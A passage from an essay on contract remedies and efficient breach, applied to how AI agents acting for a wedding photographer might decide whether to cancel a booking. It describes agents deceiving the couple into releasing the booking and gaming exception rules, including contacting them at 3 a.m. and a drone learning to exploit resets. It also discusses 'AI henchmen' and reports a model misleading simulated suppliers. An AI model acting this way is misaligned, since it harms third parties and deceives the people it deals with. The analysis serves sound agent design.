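Kansas had asked for more, at various points suggesting $3.7 million of Nebraska's gains, treble damages of $11.1 million or as much as $25 million. The Court thought $1.8 million was enough because Nebraska had changed its rules and complied ever since. If Nebraska's gain was three times Kansas's loss, Nebraska kept about half of the gain. A state that considered only the money would do the same again, unless this award led it to expect a larger one next time.

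The disgorgement did help with the cost of suing. The Kansas City Kansan's *Republican River Basin* (2015) reports that Kansas spent roughly $4.5 million on the lawsuit and on defending its water rights, so damages alone would not have covered its costs. Even with the extra $1.8 million, Kansas had about $1 million left after those costs to cover its $3.7 million loss.

Private parties can't rely heavily on the decision. The Court stressed that an agreement between states that Congress has approved is also a federal law, which gives judges wider powers. As Huang recounts, Justice Scalia dissented from the disgorgement award and dismissed section 39 as a "novel extension" with little support in decided cases.

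### Insurers that refuse to pay

American courts have openly recognized that ordinary damages are inadequate in insurance cases. A policyholder pays premiums for years, but the insurer doesn't have to pay her until after a loss, such as a house fire. By then she can't buy a substitute, because no other insurer will cover a loss that has already happened, and her own insurer may expect little more business from her.

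Under the ordinary rule, a party who fails to pay a sum owes that sum plus interest. An insurer that refuses a valid $100,000 claim therefore risks little more than having to pay it later. If 40% of refused policyholders sue and win, each refusal saves the insurer $60,000 on average, less interest and legal costs. A policyholder who can't afford to rebuild without the payment may lose her business.

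In *Gruenberg v. Aetna* (1973), the Supreme Court of California let a policyholder sue his insurers in tort for unreasonably withholding payment in bad faith, and many other states now recognize a similar claim. Tort damages can include the policyholder's wider financial losses and distress, and in serious cases a jury may add punitive damages. An insurer isn't liable for bad faith just because it was wrong to refuse payment, and in many states the policyholder must prove that the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing and either knew this or didn't care. Bad-faith liability is therefore a sanction in Cooter's sense, because it depends on the insurer's state of mind and the amount the insurer must pay jumps when its reason for refusing is a pretext rather than an honest dispute.

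The US Supreme Court has limited how far punitive damages can make up for people who never sue. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned a $145 million punitive award in a bad-faith case where the harm was $1 million, and indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the harm. But if only one policyholder in 20 would sue, the total award under the multiplier rule would be 20 times the loss.

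Courts have also been reluctant to extend bad-faith liability to other contracts. In 1984, California's supreme court allowed a tort claim against a company that denied in bad faith that it had a contract. The court overruled itself in 1995, partly because the earlier ruling had made commercial disputes harder to predict. The couple resemble a policyholder in some ways, because they may be unable to replace the photographer at the last minute and he expects no further business from them. But a court would still treat their claim as an ordinary contract case.

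### Keeping the strong remedies for opportunists

California's retreat reflects a general worry that remedies strong enough to stop bad breaches will also stop good ones. Suppose the couple have an enforceable $10,000 clause and another client offers $8,000 for the date. The photographer would gain $5,000 by cancelling and the couple would lose $2,000, for a net gain of $3,000. But he needs their consent, and they can hold out for nearly $5,000. If they ask for too much, he keeps the booking and nobody gets the $3,000. Photographers who expect such demands will also charge every couple more.

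Standen argues that routine use of court orders and disgorgement may not deter or compensate better than damages, partly because these remedies depend on a judge intervening wisely and in time. He would reserve them for cases where damages clearly don't deter enough.

Henry Smith's account of equity offers a way to pick out those cases. Equity began as the rules that England's Court of Chancery used to correct unjust results of the ordinary law, and it is the source of injunctions and specific performance. Smith, who had earlier warned about takers who search for assets that courts undervalue, sees much of equity as a response to opportunism. By this he means conduct that exploits gaps in legal rules, often without openly breaking them, in ways that lawmakers can't easily define and forbid in advance. He thinks most dealings need simple rules that people can rely on, but that judges also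 need vaguer standards, such as good faith, to apply afterwards to people who abuse those rules.

Equitable powers suit the problem of underpriced breaches because a promisor has to predict damages to find such breaches. Standen observes that the limit in *Hadley* makes damages predictable and so makes breaching easier. A judge with equitable powers could still apply that limit to the carrier who delivers late by accident, but deny it to a supplier who delays the baker's gear because he knows that damages won't cover most of her loss.

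However, vagueness alone won't deter an agent that decides by average outcome. Suppose the photographer's agent estimates a 30% chance that a judge will call the cancellation opportunistic. If the judge would take only the profit, cancelling still makes $490 on average, so the agent cancels. If the judge would instead make the photographer pay $3,000, cancelling loses $50 on average, so the agent keeps the booking.

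A judge also needs evidence of why the promisor breached. A photographer who cancels on a couple to work for a richer client can claim that he was ill that day. If an AI agent made the decision, its log may show that it compared $1,200 with $500 and cancelled. The couple's lawyer could ask the court to order the photographer to produce the log.

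## What should an AI agent weigh instead of the damages it would owe?

A log showing that the photographer's agent compared $1,200 with $500 would help the couple after the wedding. But whoever builds or instructs the agent can change the comparison beforehand. The agent could decide whether to keep a booking in at least four ways:

- It could count only damages, and cancel whenever the gain from breach, g, exceeds the price of breach, D.
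- It could estimate the couple's real loss, L, and cancel only when g exceeds all of it.
- It could keep the booking unless the couple agree to release the photographer.
- It could keep the booking as a rule, with a few narrow exceptions.

### Counting only damages

An agent that counts only damages needs to know what the new client will pay and what a court would probably award. It cancels for any offer above $3,500, so it carries out every efficient breach, but also the wasteful ones, where the offer is between $3,500 and $5,000.

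In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) expected most machines to take an economic view of the law, on which a rule only attaches a cost to an act, rather than a normative view, on which the rule forbids it. People rarely have to choose between these views, but a programmer does. To make a self-driving car respect red lights, she can instruct it never to enter the junction on red, or she can give entering on red a negative weight based on the small chance of a fine and the somewhat higher chance of an accident. An infinite weight works like a ban, but with any smaller weight the car will sometimes enter on red because the benefit is large enough.

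Lemley and Casey thought that absolute bans would seldom be practical because programmers would have to foresee every exception, such as a car needing to run a red light to escape an oncoming truck. They therefore expected most machines to be programmed to treat legal remedies as costs, which would make them the first real examples of Holmes's bad man.

Even then, the machine may not count the right costs. Lemley and Casey point out that a robot takes money into account only if someone programs it to, and that a company won't program it to avoid liability the company expects someone else to bear. Suppose a software firm earns a commission on the photographer's bookings, while he pays any damages himself. The firm would gain from an agent that ignored D. That agent would cancel the wedding booking for an offer of $3,100, which would earn the photographer an extra $100 and cost him $500.

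Designers of today's agents face a less stark choice between bans and weights. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language with some reliability. A designer can now tell an agent to keep its promises unless it has a very good reason not to, without listing all the reasons, though the agent may still judge those reasons badly.

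### Counting the couple's whole loss

An agent that correctly put the couple's loss at $2,000 would cancel only for offers above $5,000, so it would breach exactly when doing so was efficient. But it would have to know what the photographer's style is worth to the couple, which courts have found too hard to measure.

The agent does have some advantages over a court. It can read the couple's messages and count losses that the couple couldn't prove or would never sue over. A rough estimate of the loss is sometimes enough. The baker would lose $28,200 without her gear even if she hired a mixer, so an agent that estimated only a third of that, $9,400, would still refuse the $8,000 offer.

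But the agent's estimate is also a proxy for the real loss, and it can fail in the same way as damages. If the agent thought the photographer's style was worth $600 to the couple when it was really worth $1,500, it would estimate their loss at $1,100, cancel for the $4,200 offer, and destroy $800 of value, just as before.

An agent's estimates of the loss can do harm even if they are right on average. In the earlier numerical model, where every breach costs the promisee 100, predictable awards of 60 or 140 cut the total gain per contract from 25 to 21. If an agent ignores the awards but estimates the loss at 60 half the time and 140 the other half, it breaches as often at each figure as it would if that were the award, so the total is again 21. Because of the selection effect, its breaches are now concentrated where it has underestimated the loss. If its estimates were 80 and 120, the total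 would be 24. The agent's own estimates are therefore an improvement only if they are more accurate than the courts'.

The agent's estimates may also be biased in favour of its principal. Low estimates let the agent accept more offers, so training that rewards the photographer's income would also tend to reward low estimates. If the agent estimated 40 and 120, the total would fall to 20.

One safeguard would be to record the estimate when the couple book, before the agent knows of any rival offer. Another would be to get the estimate from a separate program that gains nothing from a cancellation. Asking the couple would work less well, because they could exaggerate their loss without penalty. If they claimed they would lose $10,000, the agent would turn down every offer below $13,000.

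It also matters whether the agent pays the loss it has counted. Suppose another client offers $5,500, so g is $2,500 and cancelling creates $500 of value. If the agent pays only the $500 that a court would award, the photographer keeps $2,000 and the couple are left $1,500 short. If it pays $2,000, the couple are fully compensated and the photographer still keeps $500. Payment also lets the couple challenge a bad estimate. If they receive $1,100, they can object that it is too little, but they would never see a figure that the agent used only in its own calculation.

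### Asking the couple first

An agent that cancels only with the couple's consent doesn't need to estimate their loss, because the couple decide what they would accept. It only has to know what a release is worth to the photographer. For the $4,200 offer, he would pay at most $1,200 and they would want at least $2,000, so he keeps the booking. For a $5,500 offer, any payment between $2,000 and $2,500 leaves everyone better off. Requiring consent gives the couple the protection of specific performance without going to court.

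This agent also can't credibly threaten to cancel, so the couple don't have to pay $1,100 to keep their date. An agent that counts only damages can make that threat, and the law might enforce the higher price. Stone (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View*, explains that standard economic models favour enforcing a renegotiated contract if the threat to breach was credible, because both sides then prefer the new terms to a breach. She objects that this test gives no guidance to a promisor who wants to obey the law, since whether that promisor would breach depends on what the law says. The photographer can also make his threat credible by choosing an agent that counts only damages, so a court that enforced the $1,100 payment would reward him for that choice.

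Asking first fails when the couple can't be reached in time or demand too much. In the numerical model, the total is 25 if promisors obtain every release that would create value. If they obtain only some of these releases, and their chance of success doesn't depend on the size of the gain, the total falls in proportion. Asking first then does better than counting predictable damages if at least 85% of these negotiations succeed. But half of all breaches in that model are efficient. An agent that never cancelled would lose very little if the photographer almost never received an offer above $5,000.

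The agent might also obtain the couple's consent dishonestly. If it falsely told them that the photographer was ill, or that his terms allowed him to cancel, they might release him for $500. Even a true statement, such as that a court would award only $500, could mislead them into thinking that the agent will cancel whatever they say. Their consent is good evidence of their loss only if they know that they can refuse and keep their photographer.

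### Narrow exceptions

Some promises are so costly to keep that requiring everyone's consent to break them makes little sense. Suppose the printing firm with 2,000 album orders loses its press in a fire, and printing the albums elsewhere would cost an extra $500,000. If it cancelled, its customers would lose $50 each, or $100,000 in total. The firm would need a release from all 2,000 customers, and any of them could refuse. With an exception for such cases, it could cancel the orders, pay each customer $50 and save $400,000.

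An agent could therefore keep its promises unless performing would be dangerous or illegal, or the gain from breach was at least three times a careful estimate of the loss. Before breaching for gain, it would have to seek consent and, if that failed, pay the whole estimated loss. For the wedding, this exception would apply to offers of $9,000 or more. The wide margin protects the couple from the agent's mistakes, because a breach would destroy value only if the estimate were less than a third of their true loss. But the photographer would have to turn down some good offers between $5,000 and $9,000 when he couldn't get a release.

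An exception based on these figures would not excuse every breach that people tend to forgive. In the earlier flood example, keeping the booking would cost the photographer $1,200, less than the couple's $2,000 loss, so the agent would still hire replacement equipment.

The main danger is that the agent learns to create the conditions that allow an exception. Lemley and Casey describe a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back, so it learned that leaving was a quick way to reach the centre. An agent that may cancel when it can't reach the couple might learn to ask for their consent at three in the morning, when they are unlikely to answer. The photographer could limit this by approving each exception himself and checking when the agent tried to contact the couple.

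| What the agent weighs | Offer of $4,200 | Offer of $5,500 | Offer of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages only | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Real loss, correctly estimated | Keeps booking | Cancels | Cancels |
| Real loss, estimated at $1,100 | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| The couple's consent | Keeps booking | Cancels if they accept $2,000 to $2,500 | Cancels if they accept $2,000 to $7,000 |
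| The promise, with narrow exceptions | Keeps booking | Cancels if they accept $2,000 to $2,500 | Seeks consent, but may pay $2,000 and cancel without it |

An agent that weighs only damages may do well enough in coal contracts if it pays them without waiting for a lawsuit, because damages there are usually close to the real loss. For weddings, it seems better to keep the promise, with narrow exceptions, because the couple's loss is hard to estimate, offers large enough to justify cancelling are rare, and there is usually time to ask.

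### Promisors who obey and promisors who calculate

Many people don't compare g with anything, because they think they ought to follow the law. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. Someone with an external point of view regards a legal rule only as a sign of possible punishment. Stone asks how contract law should work if some promisors take the internal point of view and others take the external one.

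An obedient promisor still has to work out what the law requires. She may think she must perform unless the promisee releases her, which amounts to asking first. Or she may accept Holmes's view that she can either perform or pay damages. Stone finds some support for Holmes's view in American law, because promisors are liable whether or not they are at fault, courts seldom order performance, and there is no general duty to hand over the profits of a breach. People who have had little contact with the law may assume that their legal duty matches their moral duty to keep a promise.

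On either reading, weak enforcement doesn't change what an obedient promisor does. If she breaches, she pays the promisee's full expectation even if he would never sue. Stone argues that she will lean towards performing when the loss is hard to measure, because paying too little violates her duty and the law doesn't reward paying too much. An agent built this way would have a reason to estimate losses generously. It would also pay the couple $2,000, since expectation damages are supposed to reflect their own valuation.

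Obedience would protect the baker less well, because the supplier could still ignore losses that the law itself excludes. Stone treats the difficulty of proving a loss as a failure of enforcement, so an obedient supplier would count the $5,000 the baker lost on pastries as well as $3,200 for bread. But foreseeability limits what the law requires him to pay, not just what a court can make him pay, so he could leave out the $20,000 airline order, which she never mentioned. He would owe $8,200 and refuse the $8,000 offer, but he would accept one of $9,000 and destroy $19,200 of value.

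A remedy that works on calculating promisors can also distort the choices of obedient ones. Suppose courts charged every photographer $3,000 for cancelling a wedding. A calculating photographer would no longer cancel for a $4,200 offer. But an obedient one might take $3,000 to be what he owes, and so refuse a $5,500 offer that is worth accepting. Stone suggests reserving the larger award for wilful breaches, which she defines as breaches where the promisor gave too little weight to the promisee's expectation. The obedient photographer could then cancel for $5,500 and pay only the couple's $2,000 loss, while the threat of the larger award would still deter the calculating one. A court would have to find out how the promisor made the decision, and an AI agent's log could make that easier.

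Obedience also becomes ambiguous when the contract sets the damages. Suppose the contract says the photographer will pay $100 if he cancels. An obedient agent might take $100 to be all it owes the couple, or it might treat $100 as too low an estimate of their loss and pay the difference. Stone adds that a promisor who had felt bound to perform might read such a clause as permission to pay instead. The models that Rizner and Krzus tested recommended breach more often when the contract had such a clause, so a designer should specify how the agent reads it.

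Stone thinks many corporations find it cheaper to follow the law as a standing policy than to weigh every case, even if they care only about profit. Someone who follows rules for this reason needs them less when she has the time and skill to decide for herself, and an AI agent could provide both. A photographer who had always kept his bookings because checking every alternative was too much trouble might start checking if an agent could do it for him, without any change in his values.

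### Would a law-following agent keep the booking?

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want designers to build agents that refuse to break important laws even when their principals tell them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever doing so benefits them. A henchman may obey most laws, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't stop him. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to Holmes's bad man, and propose that agents should instead act as if they held Hart's internal point of view, whatever mental states they do or don't have.

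They also cite David Luban's distinction between the bad man and a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and obstructs attempts to collect. They think henchmen are closer to the very bad man. The photographer's agent is merely a bad man if it cancels and sends the couple $500, but it is closer to a henchman if it cancels and relies on them not to sue.

It is uncertain whether a law-following agent would keep the booking. O'Keefe and colleagues include breaches of contract among the violations of law that an agent could commit through a computer. But the laws they consider most important for agents to follow are central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They leave open which other laws an agent must follow and how strictly, and they suspect that requiring obedience to every law would be too burdensome. Their case is strongest for agents that exercise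 government power, and a wedding photography booking involves none.

Even if the list included contract law, the agent would need a way to decide what the law requires. One method they discuss is to predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribery or hidden evidence. A court would award the couple $500, so an agent using this method could cancel, send them $500 unprompted and consider its duty done. That would help couples who can't afford to sue but leave them $1,500 short. The agent would keep the booking only if it understood its duty as performing the contract.

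*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) summarizes a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. It doesn't discuss breach of contract, but several questions raised at the meeting apply to it, including whether an agent should follow the letter of a rule or its purpose. An agent that followed the usual market measure would pay the couple $500, while one that followed the purpose of expectation damages would pay $2,000.

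The proceedings note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and suggest that AI agents probably shouldn't obey many laws perfectly. Contracts between businesses may be a good example. The purchasing agents Macaulay interviewed expected to cancel orders without paying the seller's lost profit, and an AI agent that insisted on paying it every time would upset an arrangement both sides accepted.

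Some scholars at the workshop suggested that an agent might owe fiduciary duties, meaning duties of loyalty and care, to a wide group of people and have to balance their interests. If that group included the couple, the agent could not ignore their loss. But it would have to estimate that loss, and the estimate could still be biased towards the photographer.

A photographer may not want a law-following agent. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that every legal constraint on an agent makes its principal's goals harder to achieve, and they expect healthy demand for henchmen if these are available. As one remedy, they consider having government agents refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a verified record of following the law, perhaps shown by a digital ID. A couple's booking agent could do the same. If the ID also showed that the photographer's agent cancels only with consent, he could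 charge more for his reliability.

### What developers tell their models

O'Keefe and colleagues report that AI companies already instruct their models to follow the law. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibited them from engaging in illegal activity. That rule clearly covers fraud, but it less clearly covers breach of contract, which is a civil wrong and not ordinarily a crime. On Holmes's view, an agent that cancels and pays damages has done everything the law requires.

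Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses the couple's problem more directly. Its standards for a conscientious professional include doing what one has said one will do and not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Cancelling the wedding seems to conflict with both. But the constitution leaves much to the model's judgment, and a model might decide that damages make up for the harm, or that the promise was the photographer's, not its own.

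Written principles also don't guarantee that an agent will follow them. Claude Opus 5.5, released eight months after the constitution, misled simulated suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. A photographer who wants his agent to keep its bookings should therefore say so explicitly, rather than only telling it to maximize his income, and then test what it does when a better offer arrives.
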